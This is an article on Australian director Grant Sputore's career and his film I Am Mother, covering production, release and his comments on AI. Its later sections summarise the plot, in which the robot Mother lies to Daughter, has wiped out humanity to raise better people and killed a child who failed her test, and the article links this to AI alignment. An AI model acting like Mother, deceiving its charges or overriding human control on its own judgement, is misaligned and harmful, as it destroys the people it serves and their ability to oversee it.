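# Grant Sputore: from Perth commercials to I Am Mother and after

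## How did Sputore get from film school in Perth to directing a feature?

Grant Sputore is an Australian director from Perth, Western Australia, who built his career in television commercials before making his first feature, *I Am Mother* (2019). His next, *Godzilla x Kong: Supernova*, is due in March 2027. In *I Am Mother*, a robot called Mother raises a girl called Daughter from an embryo in a bunker after humanity's extinction. A wounded woman then arrives at the door and casts doubt on what Mother has told the girl about the world outside, according to the Sundance Institute synopsis.

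The fullest account of Sputore's early years is an article Mark Naglazas wrote for PerthNow in June 2018, reproduced on Australasian Cinema's *Grant Sputore* page. It celebrates a local success and some of its praise is overstated, but it quotes Sputore and his friends at length. Sputore, then 34, had wanted to direct features since he was at school at Aquinas College, and his parents encouraged him. In Wixson's *Sundance 2019 Interview* (2019), he recalled filming his friends in the backyard and watching movies all night with his father.

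Sputore studied film and television at Curtin University in Perth in the early 2000s. Two classmates, Zak Hilditch and Ben Young, had the same ambition. The three watched films together, argued over Wes Anderson and Paul Thomas Anderson, shared script ideas, worked on each other's projects and sometimes acted in them. Young told Naglazas that he got more out of the people and the equipment than out of the classes. Sputore gave the school more credit, and doubted that any of them would be doing what they do without it. As a student, he liked films such as *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, and he describes his early work as surreal and a bit obscure. He said he became brave enough to admit that he found as much artistry in Spielberg only in the decade or so after film school.

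After Curtin he started a production company, The Penguin Empire, with Sam Price, a university friend who was his editor. They made motion graphics, music videos and television advertisements. Sputore told Naglazas that a Western Australian filmmaker who would not move east could build a career only by going "cap in hand" to local companies for work, so he and Price decided to make their own. Naglazas's own explanation is that the pair also did not want to wait for government support, which comes in small amounts every few years until a director has enough experience to apply for more. That may well be right, though the state agency ScreenWest did fund Sputore's first short film, and the national agency Screen Australia later funded his placement on another director's feature.

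Hilditch and Young took different routes. Hilditch worked in his father's biscuit-making business by day and made features at night for almost nothing. *The Actress* (2005) cost $700. Because he had no investors to satisfy, he could learn the craft by making full-length films. In 2014, his *These Final Hours* was chosen from more than 1,500 submissions for Directors' Fortnight, a section of the Cannes festival. Young, who had co-hosted a children's cooking show at 15, spent his twenties making behind-the-scenes documentaries, music videos, children's television and nine short films, and called himself a jack of all trades. His first feature, *Hounds of Love*, opened at Venice in 2016.

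Sputore took the longest of the three to reach a feature. His route gave him paid practice with professional crews, which Hilditch's biscuit job did not, but Hilditch had been making features for some fourteen years by the time *I Am Mother* premiered in January 2019. Sputore, who had built a company around staying in Perth, has said that his friend's selection for Cannes "blew the doors off" because it showed him that someone could work at the highest level and still live there.

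### *Legacy*, Michael Lloyd Green and the Western

While the company was getting established, Sputore directed *Legacy* (2008), a short drama written by Ron Elliott, who had been his lecturer at Curtin. According to AustLit, the story takes place in Western Australia in 1943. Donald, a soldier home on leave, tries one final time to rescue his brother from a future that their father has shaped without meaning to. Shortfilmwire lists the film at 15 minutes, with James Fraser and Murray Dowsett in the cast, and dates it to 2007 rather than AustLit's 2008. Sputore shot the underwater scenes in his parents' backyard pool.

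*Legacy* mattered most because it led Sputore to Michael Lloyd Green, a young American screenwriter he met at its premiere at the Palm Springs International Film Festival in California. They liked the same films and, Sputore told Naglazas, the same food. The premiere's date fits what Sputore told Wixson in early 2019, that he and Green had been collaborators for ten years.

The first screenplay Sputore and Green wrote together was a Western. It drew a good deal of attention and a Hollywood producer joined the project, but no one would finance it. In Lines's *Interview with I AM MOTHER Director Grant Sputore* (2019), Sputore said the material was dark and difficult, and he wasn't sure enough people would want to see it to justify the cost. He thought such a film needed actors whose names alone could get it approved and a director with far more power than he had. Even then, he doubted it would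 make financial sense. He and Green still loved the characters and the world, and he could imagine the story as a streaming series, where he thought a mature audience would be more willing to follow something dark and complicated.

Sputore described the failure years later, after he had finished a film, and no financier's account is on record to compare with his. Still, he is unusually unsentimental about a pet project, and his account offers a practical lesson about writing what the market will support. When the pair looked for an idea that could be their first film, they settled on one with a robot, a girl and a stranger in a bunker. That script later made the Black List, an annual survey of admired unproduced screenplays.

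### Television, and a place on someone else's film

Sputore next worked on longer drama in *Castaway*, a children's adventure series about teenagers shipwrecked on the Western Australian coast who must track down the scientist holding their parents. Screen Australia lists the series as 26 episodes of 24.5 minutes, completed in 2009. Swedish television showed it first, in late 2010, and the Seven Network broadcast it in Australia in 2011. Sputore directed episodes 13 to 16, in which the main characters prepare to leave a camp of abandoned children and then set off across country with a cart. Ben Young directed episodes 5 to 8 and wrote one of them.

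His four episodes total about 98 minutes, roughly the length of a feature. But the job differed from directing a feature because he joined mid-series, after other people had chosen the cast and set the look, and other writers supplied all four scripts.

He got a closer view of feature directing through the Director's Attachment Scheme, which lets emerging directors learn from experienced ones on a working production. The Australian Directors Guild ran the scheme and Screen Australia funded it. According to ScreenHub's *ADG* news item, Sputore was the first director they chose. He joined Kriv Stenders on *Kill Me Three Times*, a feature Stenders was about to shoot in Western Australia. IF Magazine dates the attachment to 2014, but Screen Australia's *Kelli Cross announced as Director's Attachment on Rachel Perkin's Jasper Jones* (2015) lists it among the three attachments of 2013. Screen Australia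 is the better source because it funded the scheme. Stephen McCallum, who also directed commercials at The Penguin Empire, had another of that year's attachments.

### The commercials and "Break the Barrier"

Advertising remained Sputore's day job. AustLit lists Alcoholics Anonymous, the University of Western Australia and St John Ambulance among his clients, and much of the work that won notice was public-service advertising. *P(enguin)ADC*, a post by The Penguin Empire about Perth's annual advertising awards, reports that the company won Silvers for two campaigns he directed, "Make Smoking History" and "Horsepower". "Horsepower" also made him a finalist for direction at AWARD, the Australasian advertising awards, but he did not win. Campaign Brief's *Sydney-based production company Photoplay Films signs Perth director Grant Sputore* (2014) says the Perth awards named him commercial director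 of the year two years in a row, but this is a press release from a company with an interest in promoting him.

Sputore became known beyond Perth through "Break the Barrier", an advertisement that The Brand Agency of Perth made for St John Ambulance Western Australia to sell first-aid courses. It went to air on 13 April 2014. The agency's creative team, Craig Buchanan and David Donald, came up with the idea. *Parent's nightmare makes uncompromising case for first-aid training* (Miller, 2014) reports that the agency pitched six concepts, and that the client picked this one and then doubled the budget so that it could be made properly. Sputore directed and edited the advertisement, Kelvin Munro of The Penguin Empire produced it, Allan Myles shot it, and the Perth company Last Pixel handled the effects.

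The full version lasts 60 seconds. *Hard-hitting ad from The Brand Agency, Perth* (Daniels, 2014) describes the opening, in which a calm, contented mother watches her little boy playing in a pool. He jumps in, hits his head and goes under. His mother runs and leaps in after him but, according to D&AD's *Break the Barrier* page, lands on top of the water and cannot get through it. She crawls across the surface as if it were glass, pounding at it while her son drowns underneath. The film lingers here on her growing despair, according to the agency's summary in the Love the Work archive of Cannes entries. It ends with the line "If you don't know first aid you can't help."

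For the scene, Sputore had to make a woman appear to lie on water and a child appear to strike his head. He also needed a performance strong enough to keep viewers from wondering how he had done it. He told Miller that the biggest win was finding the actress, Alison Van Reeken, and that the technical work would have been pointless without someone who could make the scene feel real. Buchanan also singled out the performance when he praised Sputore's direction.

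Most readers who commented on Campaign Brief's launch report, *St John Ambulance WA launches confronting new first aid campaign*, admired the craft, but several thought the metaphor didn't work. They objected that the woman on screen cannot reach her child, whereas a parent without training can reach the child but doesn't know what to do. One reader worried that viewers would miss the idea, and another wanted the advertisement off the air because it was giving a child nightmares. The complaint about the metaphor seems fair, but the problem does not appear to have hurt sales. ADMA's *Break the barrier* case summary records a 34% rise in course bookings in 12 weeks, against a target of 20% year on year, and $2.53 million in revenue against a target of $2 million. The campaign also ran on radio, in print and online, so these results can't be attributed to the film alone.

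Its prizes need some sorting, since The Penguin Empire's own biography of Sputore speaks only of recognition at "every major advertising award show around the world". These are the wins that someone other than the company confirms:

- Bronze in Film at the 2014 Clios, an international advertising competition, in Clio Awards' *Break the Barrier* entry.
- Silver at AWARD in 2014, which AWARD's *Break the Barrier* listing credits to The Brand Agency, and a separate Bronze, which AWARD's *Break The Barrier* listing credits to The Penguin Empire.
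- TV Ad of the Year at the 2014 awards of the trade publication Mumbrella (2014), again with the agency as the winner.
- Silver at the 2014 Perth awards, as Campaign Brief's *Marketforce and The Brand Agency dominate 2014 PADC Awards* (2014) reported.
- A Graphite Pencil for television commercials in 2015 from D&AD, the British design and advertising body.

The advertisement was shortlisted once at the Cannes Lions, the best known of these competitions, but won no Lion, according to Love the Work's *BREAK THE BARRIER* record. The Penguin Empire's *Cannes Finalist*, published at the time, also claims only a finalist place. The shortlisting was for direction, so it recognised Sputore's work rather than the agency's idea. The Penguin Empire is the only source for four more results. Its *Two Wins @ Spikes* reports two Bronzes at Spikes Asia, one of them for direction, and a Silver at Ad Stars,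 while its *London International* reports a finalist place for direction at the London International Awards.

The attention got him representation outside Perth. Production companies that make commercials sign directors to their rosters and put them forward to advertising agencies for jobs. Photoplay Films in Sydney signed Sputore in 2014, soon after the Mumbrella win. He later moved to another Australian company, Scoundrel, which cited the St John prizes when it signed him, according to Campaign Brief's *Jim Hosking and Grant Sputore join Scoundrel*. He had no representation in the United States or Britain until June 2019, when Park Pictures signed him. An executive producer there told SHOOT that *I Am Mother* had made the company want him.

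### What he took from advertising

When Lines compared him with Ridley Scott, who also started in advertising, Sputore said he could not have made *I Am Mother* without the "training ground" of commercials. They gave him experience on sets, telling stories and working with actors, and made him comfortable with visual effects. He said this in the year he signed with Park Pictures, so he had some reason to speak well of commercials, but "Break the Barrier" supports what he said about actors and effects. It depends on an actress making an impossible physical situation believable without the effects distracting from her performance. *I Am Mother*, whose title character is a performer in a robot suit, requires much the same thing for far longer.

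Commercials could not teach Sputore to tell a long story, and before *I Am Mother* the longest of his own was the 15-minute *Legacy*. He already knew some of his colleagues on the feature, including Munro, who had produced "Break the Barrier" and was one of the film's producers. Sputore told Naglazas that he had tried to bring in Western Australian companies, including Last Pixel, even after the shoot moved to Adelaide.

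## How was I Am Mother written, made and sold?

Green wrote the screenplay of *I Am Mother*, and he and Sputore share the story credit. Netflix (2019) and The Penguin Empire both list these credits. Naglazas, however, attributed the script to both men, and Lines called Green the co-writer. Sputore's own account fits the official credits. In Reed's *Interview with Director Grant Sputore and Stars Clara Rugaard and Hilary Swank* (2019), he said the film began when he was struck by the idea of growing up with a robot for a parent, and that he and Green planned it together before Green wrote it.

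Sputore and Green planned the film over Skype, often through the night, because Green was in the United States and Sputore was in Perth. After a quick outline, they spent about a month on a beat sheet, a plan of each scene and the moments within it. Green then spent a month or two writing the script. At a Sydney panel that the fan convention Supanova later wrote up, Sputore recalled that they argued a lot, and that when neither would give way, they looked for a solution better than what either had been pitching.

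His interviews differ on the details. He told Reed at Sundance in January 2019 that the outline took four or five days and that a couple more drafts followed the first. Later that year he told Lines that the outline took about three days and that there were four or five drafts. Both times he said the whole job took about a year, and small discrepancies like these are to be expected when someone recalls work from several years earlier.

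Sputore and Green emailed Weta Workshop, the New Zealand company that made props and creatures for *The Lord of the Rings*, before they had a producer or knew anyone there. They sent the script once the company showed interest. Weta Workshop Design Studio's *I AM MOTHER* dates the first design work on the robot to August 2015, sixteen months before the script made the Black List.

### What changed between drafts

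In the first draft, Daughter had a brother from the start of the story. Sputore explained in Pearson's *‘I Am Mother’ Director Grant Sputore on Creating That Amazing Robot* (2019) that this gave her someone to confide in, which weakened a story partly about isolation. Without him, she has to choose between Mother and The Woman on her own. Sputore thought this change was probably the biggest they made.

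The world outside the bunker took longer to settle. One version was too close to *Mad Max*, and another, a city overgrown with plants, reminded them of *I Am Legend*. They ended up with a charred landscape that is slowly being restored. The story left the bunker in every draft, though. Sputore told Lines that films with three characters in one location tend to end with somebody walking out of the front door into the light, probably because anything more costs money, and he wanted to go further. The finished film stays underground until about the 75th minute.

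Timothy White of Southern Light Films, who produced the film with Munro, told the New Zealand Film Commission that some developments in the robot's design process changed story beats.

### The money and the move to Adelaide

Sputore and Munro first planned to make a small film in Western Australia for as little money as possible. Screenwest supported the project from early development, and Sputore told Lines that they had finance in place to shoot in the state.

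The Black List changed the scale of the project. According to No Film School (2016), more than 250 film executives each name up to ten favourite scripts of the year, and a script needs at least six mentions to get in. The compilers insist that it is a "most liked" list, not a ranking of the best. The 2016 edition had 73 scripts. The Independent's *2016 Black List* gives 14 votes to *Mother*, as the script was then called, and names Green alone as its writer. The leader, a Madonna biopic, had 48, according to Women and Hollywood's *Black List 2016 Topped by Elyse Hollander’s Script about Madonna* (2016).

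The project was under way before this listing, although Lines suggested to Sputore that the film began with it. Early design work had already been done, and The Penguin Empire's *MOTHER on the Black List* described the project as entering the last stages of pre-production. The listing did bring attention. Australasian Cinema's copy of the Naglazas article describes a flood of Hollywood offers, including one from Scott Free, Ridley Scott's company. Sputore and Munro chose Rhea Films, which had invested in the Tom Cruise film *American Made*. Naglazas put the enlarged budget at "$10-million-plus" without specifying the currency, and the funders' announcements give no figure. White still called it a low-budget film afterwards, which is fair for science fiction with an Oscar-winning star and a robot in the lead.

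Screen Australia, the national agency, then announced public production funding alongside Screenwest and the South Australian Film Corporation in *Grant Sputore to make his feature film debut with sci-fi thriller Mother* (4 May 2017). Hercules Film Investments was financing the film, and two South Australian companies, Rising Sun Pictures and Kojo, were also investing. Rising Sun was to do the visual effects. Sally Caplan, Screen Australia's head of production, pointed to the film's three female protagonists and to the rarity of Australian science fiction.

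That last arrangement had ended by 18 October, when the South Australian Film Corporation published *Academy Award Winner Hilary Swank to Star in Sci-Fi Thriller* (2017). Rising Sun was no longer listed as a backer, and the list now included two other effects companies, Fin and Blockhead, and the Adelaide Film Festival. New Zealand also contributed through a grant that returns 20% of qualifying spending on effects work there, provided the production spends at least NZ$500,000. White said the producers had planned with this grant in mind.

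By then the production had left Western Australia. Naglazas attributed the move to the film's expanded scale, while Sputore told Lines that Perth did not have enough stage space for a story set almost entirely in an invented interior. Adelaide Studios had two sound stages, the larger of them bigger than the one in Perth, and the production still had to find a third. According to Ausfilm (2019), which promotes Australia as a place to make films, the crew built the bunker partly in the studio's set-construction workshop. The South Australian agency was also an investor, so space may not have been the only attraction. But its chief executive described the production as 90% studio-based, which makes Sputore's explanation convincing.

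### Casting and filming

Clara Rugaard was the first lead to be cast. Sputore had been searching widely in Australia for someone to play Daughter when Rugaard's British agent, who had come across the much-forwarded script, encouraged her to record an audition. The tape arrived unannounced and, he told Reed, convinced him to cast her.

Swank joined much later. In May 2017 the producers were still looking for an actress to play The Woman, then called Drifter, and they announced Swank just after shooting began. Sputore had admired her toughness in *Million Dollar Baby* but never expected to get her for a cheap film in Western Australia. He credits the Black List with making her take the project seriously. She had to trust a director who had not made a feature, whereas Rose Byrne, who voices Mother, could watch the film before agreeing to be in it.

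Robinson's *'I Am Mother'*, a preview for the website What's on Netflix, gives the shooting dates as 14 October 2017 to 3 January 2018. According to Screen Australia's *I Am Mother*, Sputore storyboarded almost the entire film with previsualisation, rough computer versions of scenes that let a director test shots before filming them.

The production filmed the exteriors on the coast near Auckland. Sputore told Pearson he had to fight for this because it was far from the stages in Adelaide. The landscapes available in South Australia had yellow dirt and bright blue skies, and he feared they would bring back the *Mad Max* look he and Green had already written out of the script. Location photographs won his colleagues over. On the beach, the tide kept coming in while Rugaard sat against a log, so the crew moved the log up the shore and dug trenches out of shot to divert the waves.

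### How the robot worked

Mother is mostly a practical effect, meaning the robot was physically in front of the camera. Sputore wanted this from the start, partly because he loved the creatures and robots of *Alien*, *Predator* and *RoboCop*. He also told Pearson that if a computer-generated Mother fell slightly short, viewers would immediately lose their immersion in the film.

The robot suit was difficult to design because it had to hide a person without looking like one. Weta's Christian Pearce began with some extreme shapes but soon moved closer to the human form, because the filmmakers wanted audiences to relate to the character. Luke Hawker, who was supervising the project at Weta and had acting experience, auditioned and won the part. His colleagues then altered the design to fit his body. They sculpted a prototype in black foam around him, scanned it, and used the scan to model nearly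 300 components. An aluminium frame surrounded his body like a roll cage, and he wore the robot's 3D-printed titanium hands as gloves. The suit also contained more than 700 LED lights and the motors that moved the face.

The New Zealand Film Commission says the robot Mother took 16 weeks to build, including prototypes, while The Penguin Empire's *MOTHER @ San Diego Comic Con* gives six months. Both sources give about a year for the design.

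Two people performed Mother on set. Hawker moved the body while Tim Domett, a Weta technician behind the camera, worked the facial expressions by remote puppetry, following choreography he had developed with Sputore. Rugaard told Reed and other journalists that the suit weighed 42 kilograms and that Hawker could see and move very little in it. To point Mother's lens at Rugaard, he had to look slightly away from her. The crew also learned to avoid camera angles that did not work.

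In return, the actors had a robot on set to act with. This mattered most with the toddlers who play Daughter as a small child. The crew spent time getting them comfortable with the robot, and Sputore said the film shows their genuine reactions to what they took to be a robot. It would be hard to get those reactions from a toddler facing someone in a green suit.

The production had only one suit and could not afford a spare. Hawker wanted to sprint down the corridors in it, but Sputore would not let him because a bad fall could have ended the production. For shots that put the suit at risk, the filmmakers used a digital Mother built by Fin's Sydney office, which LBBOnline, an advertising trade site, describes as interchangeable with the real one. Fin had also tested designs early on, and Weta used the results in the suit. On *I Am Mother*, his page of drawings for the film, Pearce estimates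 that the crew captured 90% of Mother's shots entirely in camera, though this is his understanding rather than a count.

Byrne recorded the voice last, over four days in a studio after the shoot. Sputore wanted it to be polished enough for a large corporation to have chosen it for its product, but also able to convey affection and danger. The character on screen combines Hawker's body, Domett's work on the face and Byrne's voice, with Fin's animation for the riskier moments.

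### Sundance and Netflix

Producers of independent films often sell distribution rights separately for each territory (a country or region) before the film is finished. IF Magazine reported in October 2018 that Mister Smith Entertainment, which handled sales outside North America, had sold I Am Mother in every major territory except China, based on the cast, the script and early footage. StudioCanal, which had the rights for Australia and New Zealand, was so confident of a good American release that it held back its own release date, hoping to use the American campaign to promote the film in those two countries.

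Audiences at the Adelaide Film Festival saw a work-in-progress cut on 12 October 2018. Robinson's date of 3 July for the end of post-production therefore seems too early, especially as IF Magazine was still writing that month that Byrne "will voice" the robot. According to Screen Daily, the film caused a stir among buyers at the American Film Market in November.

*I Am Mother* premiered at Sundance on 25 January 2019. Netflix bought the North American rights shortly afterwards, as TheWrap's *Hilary Swank’s ‘I Am Mother’ Lands at Netflix* (2019) and others reported. Co-producer Anna Vincent told IF Magazine that several parties had competed and that Netflix made the strongest offer. None of these reports gives a price.

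Netflix said it had already bought the rights for several international territories and was now adding North America. Other distributors kept the rights for their own territories, so descriptions of the deal as a worldwide purchase are wrong. The European Audiovisual Observatory records cinema releases in Lithuania and Latvia on 12 July, in Estonia on 19 July and in Germany on 22 August.

This patchwork explains most of the confusion over the release date. Netflix released the film on 7 June 2019 in North America, Britain and other territories. In Australia, StudioCanal had planned to open it in cinemas on 18 July, so Robinson told readers there not to expect it on Netflix. Australasian Cinema still lists 18 July as the release date. But Knox (2019), in *Airdate*, announced that the film would be on Netflix in Australia from 7 June, and Australians first saw it there, apart from festival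 audiences. Some sources give 7 July, which matches none of these releases and is probably a mistake for 7 June.

### Reviews, awards and audience

Most reviewers recommended the film, but with reservations that its Rotten Tomatoes score does not show. Rotten Tomatoes gives the percentage of reviews that are favourable, however mildly, while Metacritic averages how favourable they are. Before the Netflix release, Robinson found 86% from 21 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and 56 out of 100 on Metacritic. Ausfilm reported 92% on 26 June 2019. By June 2026, *I Am Mother* had 89% from 79 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, with 75% approval from audiences. IMDb lists its Metacritic score as 64, from 16 reviews.

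Nearly all the critics admired the robot, but they disagreed about whether the thriller around it worked. The *Los Angeles Times* counted the film among the smarter science fiction films of recent years, and *Rolling Stone* gave it three and a half stars in a review that survives as Rolling Stone India's *‘I Am Mother’ Review* (2019). Matthew Passantino of Film Threat thought the accumulating twists turned it from eerie to tedious. Dan Slevin, in RNZ's *Hilary Swank* (2019), thought the execution fell short of the ideas.

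Ausfilm's promotional extract from David Rooney's *Hollywood Reporter* review quoted his praise for an "uncommonly ambitious feature debut" and its "fabulous A.I. creation". It left out his main complaint, that Sputore was so taken with the technology that he lost his grip on the suspense and the emotion. The review aggregator Telescope Film preserves that criticism, which is pointed because Sputore had told interviewers he wanted to reach the heart and the head equally.

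The film received two nominations at the 2019 AACTA Awards, Australia's national film and television prizes, but won neither. South Australian Film Corporation's *South Australia sweeps 2019 AACTA Award nominations* (2019) lists Swank for supporting actress, and Jonathan Dearing and Chris Spry of Fin for visual effects. The effects nomination went to the makers of the digital Mother rather than the makers of the suit. According to IMDb, the sound editors won a prize from their guild.

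It is harder to establish how many people watched the film. Sputore told Lines that Netflix had shown the filmmakers its viewing figures and forbidden them to share them, but that "millions upon millions" had seen it. The best public evidence comes from Britain, where Netflix was trying out weekly rankings. VODzilla.co's *Black Mirror the most popular TV series on Netflix UK* (2019), published six days after the release, lists *I Am Mother* fourth among all titles and second among films, behind *Spider-Man: Homecoming*. Netflix counted only people who had watched at least 70% of a film, and it published the ranking without the numbers. Its title-by-title viewing reports began too late to help, since the first covered January to June 2023, as Axios' *Netflix releases first-ever engagement report* (2023) describes. In European cinemas, the Observatory counted 37,943 tickets sold, more than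 four-fifths of them in Germany.

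## What has Sputore said about AI, and what does the film show?

*I Am Mother* opens in an automated bunker holding 63,000 human embryos, one day after an unexplained event has wiped out humanity. Mother switches on, picks one embryo, grows it into a baby in 24 hours and raises the girl alone. A caption then moves the story to 13,867 days after the extinction, or almost 38 years, but Daughter is only about half that age. Looper's *The Ending Of I Am Mother Explained* points out that this mismatch is an early clue that Mother is hiding something.

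Mother has told Daughter that contamination makes the outside world deadly. When The Woman arrives at the airlock with a gunshot wound, Daughter lets her in and hides her, but a struggle over The Woman's pistol alerts Mother. The Woman says that there is no contamination, that robots like Mother hunt people, and that other survivors are hiding in a mine. Mother claims that a human shot The Woman. Daughter operates on the wound, compares the bullet with one from the pistol, and finds that The Woman is telling the truth.

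Mother gives Daughter the exam she has been studying for, which includes a psychological test. Daughter passes, and as a reward Mother lets her choose the next embryo, a boy. Daughter then searches Mother's records and learns that she is Mother's third child, and that Mother killed the second for failing her exam.

Daughter tries to leave with The Woman, who threatens her until Mother opens the airlock. Outside, robots are replanting a burnt landscape. The Woman lives in a shipping container on a beach. She fled the mine years ago and knows of nobody else alive, so her promise of other people was a lie.

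Daughter goes back for her brother. Mother lets her hold the baby once she has put down her weapon, then explains that she is a single mind running all the robots and that she caused the extinction. She had concluded that humanity would destroy itself, and she set out to raise better people. Daughter asks Mother to trust her with her brother and the embryos. Mother agrees, and Daughter shoots the robot. Another of Mother's bodies finds The Woman through a tracker hidden in her bag, tells her that Mother let her live only while she was useful, and closes the door with the two of them inside. In the last scene, Daughter sings to the baby and looks at the embryos that are now hers to raise.

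Looper argues that Mother arranged The Woman's visit as part of the exam. Mother's last speech to her supports this. An earlier scene fits less well, because Mother presses a finger into The Woman's wound to find out where the other survivors are, which she should already know if she arranged the visit. Looper also suggests that The Woman may be one of the first children Mother grew, which would fit her apparent age. When Reed asked whether the resemblance between Swank and Rugaard was deliberate, Sputore said there was an interesting conversation to be had, but he wanted to avoid spoilers.

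### The ethics lesson and the trolley problem

Early in the film, Mother sets Daughter a problem in medical ethics. A doctor has five patients who will each die without a different organ, and no organs are available. A sixth patient arrives with a condition that will kill him unless the doctor treats it, and his organs match all five. The doctor can treat him and let the five die, or let him die and use his organs to save them.

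Mother reminds Daughter of Jeremy Bentham's answer. Bentham was the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's wellbeing. *The Artistic Pro-Life Theme in Netflix's I Am Mother* (Travis, 2019) quotes the film's wording, that a person must "minimize the pain to the greatest number possible". Bentham's own axiom is about the greatest happiness of the greatest number, but Mother's version mentions only pain, and a rule that only minimizes pain would allow killing everyone painlessly. Green may not have intended anything by the change, but it fits Mother's character.

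Mother then makes the case harder by asking whether Daughter should give up her own life if she were both the doctor and the only match for the five. Daughter wants to know whether the five are honest or lazy, since she might be dying for murderers who would go on to harm more people. Mother asks whether she doesn't feel that every human has intrinsic value and an equal right to life. Daughter replies that she did last month, when Mother was teaching Kant, the German philosopher who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means.

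Green's *Mother* (2016), a draft of the screenplay dated 2 February, doesn't include the joke. In this draft, Daughter says flatly that a murderer shouldn't have the same rights as a doctor. Mother then reassures her that the coming exam tests Mother's competence more than hers, which is less reassuring to anyone who knows what happened to the previous child.

Sputore told Reed that the lesson was a less familiar version of the trolley problem, and perhaps better connected to what happens in the film. The trolley problem grew out of a 1967 essay by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. In its usual form, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Most people think it is right to switch. But Kazez (2017) observes in *The Transplant Scenario in Fiction and Film* that a surgeon who uses one healthy patient as an organ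 bank for five others must surely be a villain, although the numbers are the same.

One explanation is that killing is worse than letting someone die, but switching the trolley also kills. Another is that the surgeon uses the patient, whereas the trolley rescue would still work if the person on the side track jumped clear. Mother's case falls between the surgeon and trolley cases because her doctor only has to withhold treatment from the man, but the plan still depends on his death.

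In Francisco's *'I Am Mother' Editor Explains Ending*, the film's editor, Sean Lahiff, describes the sixth patient as healthy. That is the surgeon's case rather than the case Mother poses, but it is closer to what she has done. She killed almost everyone so that better people could replace them, rather than standing by while humanity died of its own faults. When she lets Daughter shoot her, she resembles the doctor in the second half of the lesson, who dies for her patients, except that Mother has many other bodies and loses very little.

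Travis thinks Mother acts on Bentham's principle while Daughter, despite her joke, leans towards Kant's. That fits Daughter's later behaviour, when she won't abandon her brother. In the classroom, though, she objects because of the consequences, worrying about the harm the five might do if they lived, which shows she has learned more from Mother than Travis allows.

### What Sputore said in 2019

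Sputore discussed AI in interviews and panels in 2019 while promoting *I Am Mother*. He returned most often to the question of what values to give a machine that makes its own decisions, and he did not take a position on AI policy in any of them.

Sputore and Green told the film-ticketing site Fandango at Sundance in January that they had been thinking about whether they were ready to be parents and about the emergence of AI. The film's premise combined the two, and left them asking what values an AI parent would have. Later that year, Sputore told a Supanova audience that he had not felt ready for parenthood at all, because a parent has to teach someone to be good and he had no idea how.

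Sputore discussed the question most fully in an interview with Wixson, which the horror site Daily Dead published on 5 February. He said AI was developing so fast that people would have to decide what values to instil in a sentient machine that could make its own decisions. He thought this was not wildly different from what a parent faces. His point also applies to machines that aren't sentient, because any machine that acts by itself needs some basis for choosing.

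When Wixson said that technology didn't seem to be heading anywhere good, Sputore answered that it "could really go either way" and that he hoped for the best. At the premiere in January, according to Sloan Science & Film's *I Am Mother At Sundance*, he had told the audience that people worry about existential changes in the world, and that robots would either save us from them or probably hasten them.

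He sounded more hopeful on 7 June, the day the film reached Netflix. In Bloody Disgusting's *'I Am Mother' Robot is Almost Entirely Practical, Director Grant Sputore Reveals* (2019), he said that technology "isn't to be feared", since it had allowed humanity to thrive. But he distinguished a smartphone from an AI system that can navigate the world and make its own decisions. He also said he had put the classroom scene early in the film to make viewers ask how different programming a machine is from educating a child. He thought machine learning made that question messier and more interesting.

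That June, Sputore described machine learning in a Film School Rejects interview, which another site reposted as *Talking Love and Robots with the Director of 'I Am Mother'* (2019). He said a program takes in a huge amount of data, tries different things and measures the results against its "own internal criteria", which is how it could listen to all of Mozart and write a new piece. He thought he had learned to make films in much the same way, by watching a great many of them. He had no complaint about machines making art and found the process fascinating.

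His description is wrong in one important way. A program's developers normally choose its criteria, not the program itself. They set a measure of success, and the program learns whatever scores well on it, which may not be quite what they wanted. So the process he was describing already involves the problem of values he had raised with Wixson.

Also on 7 June, the film site SlashFilm published Pearson's interview, in which Sputore talked about Atlas, the two-legged Boston Dynamics robot that was a model for Mother. In the videos the filmmakers watched while designing her, Atlas stumbled through a forest and could barely keep its balance. Sputore said that about a year later, on set, Hawker showed him a new video of Atlas doing flips. Robotics, he said, was "moving at light speed". The dates of the design work and the shoot suggest the gap was closer to two years, which is still quick. But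 Mother is dangerous because of her judgement, and better balance isn't evidence that a robot's judgement has improved.

Sputore made his boldest claim about AI to Lines, whose interview for Film Inquiry appeared after the Netflix release. He said AI threatens to be "orders of magnitude smarter than humans". He likened humans to dogs who think they are clever because they can do tricks, and said we could no more foresee what AI would do than a dog could imagine making a mobile phone. He was defending a plot device at the time, the film's 24-hour pregnancy. Even so, this remark is the hardest to reconcile with his comparison with parenthood.

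### Raising a child and training a machine

The comparison with parenting clarifies part of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims and values its makers intend. Parents can't give a child a rule for every situation, so they try to instil values that will carry over to situations they never thought of. Developers have the same difficulty. Both also have to teach goodness without agreeing on what it is, as Sputore told Bloody Disgusting. Good behaviour under supervision is also limited evidence of how a child or an AI system will behave without it. In the film, Daughter is an excellent pupil, but she hides a stranger from Mother as soon as she has a reason to.

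The comparison between raising a child and training an AI breaks down because the two learners start with different things. A baby has a human brain and body. She feels pain and becomes attached to her caregivers long before anyone teaches her ethics, and parents build on this without having to think about it. An AI system has none of that biology, so whatever it has in place of human feeling has to come from its design and training.

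The difference in power matters even more. A child starts out weaker than her parents and ends up roughly their equal, and many other adults can restrain her if she turns out badly. In Sputore's picture of AI, the parent ends up as the dog. Philosophy Talk's *#FrancisOnFilm*, a philosopher's post about the film, raises the question of whether ideal mothering is desirable or whether "good enough" mothering is better, as the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott argued. Good enough is a sensible standard for children, since most parental mistakes are survivable, but it is much less comforting for a machine that controls every robot on Earth.

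Parents generally hope their children will learn to think for themselves. Sputore told Lines that Daughter's story is complete because she stops believing what she is told and makes up her own mind about right and wrong. That is a happy ending for Daughter, but Mother had already done the same when she decided to wipe out her makers. The parent analogy does not explain how to raise an AI to think for itself without risking that catastrophe.

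The film never shows the people who built Mother, so it leaves out the half of Sputore's question that concerns programmers. Instead, it shows a machine training a human. Mother treats her children rather as a developer treats versions of a program, training one, testing it, and starting again if it fails. The film is most effective on AI when Daughter finds out that Mother sees no difference between discarding a failed version of a program, which is ordinary practice, and murdering a child who fails.

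### Does Mother love humanity?

In an interview at Sundance, published on 14 August, Sputore told Reed that the film was a deliberate response to a long history of screen robots that want to kill us because they see us as a threat. Mother, he said, "loves humanity". In June he told Film School Rejects that most film robots worry about themselves or their own species, while Mother wants what is best for the humans in her charge.

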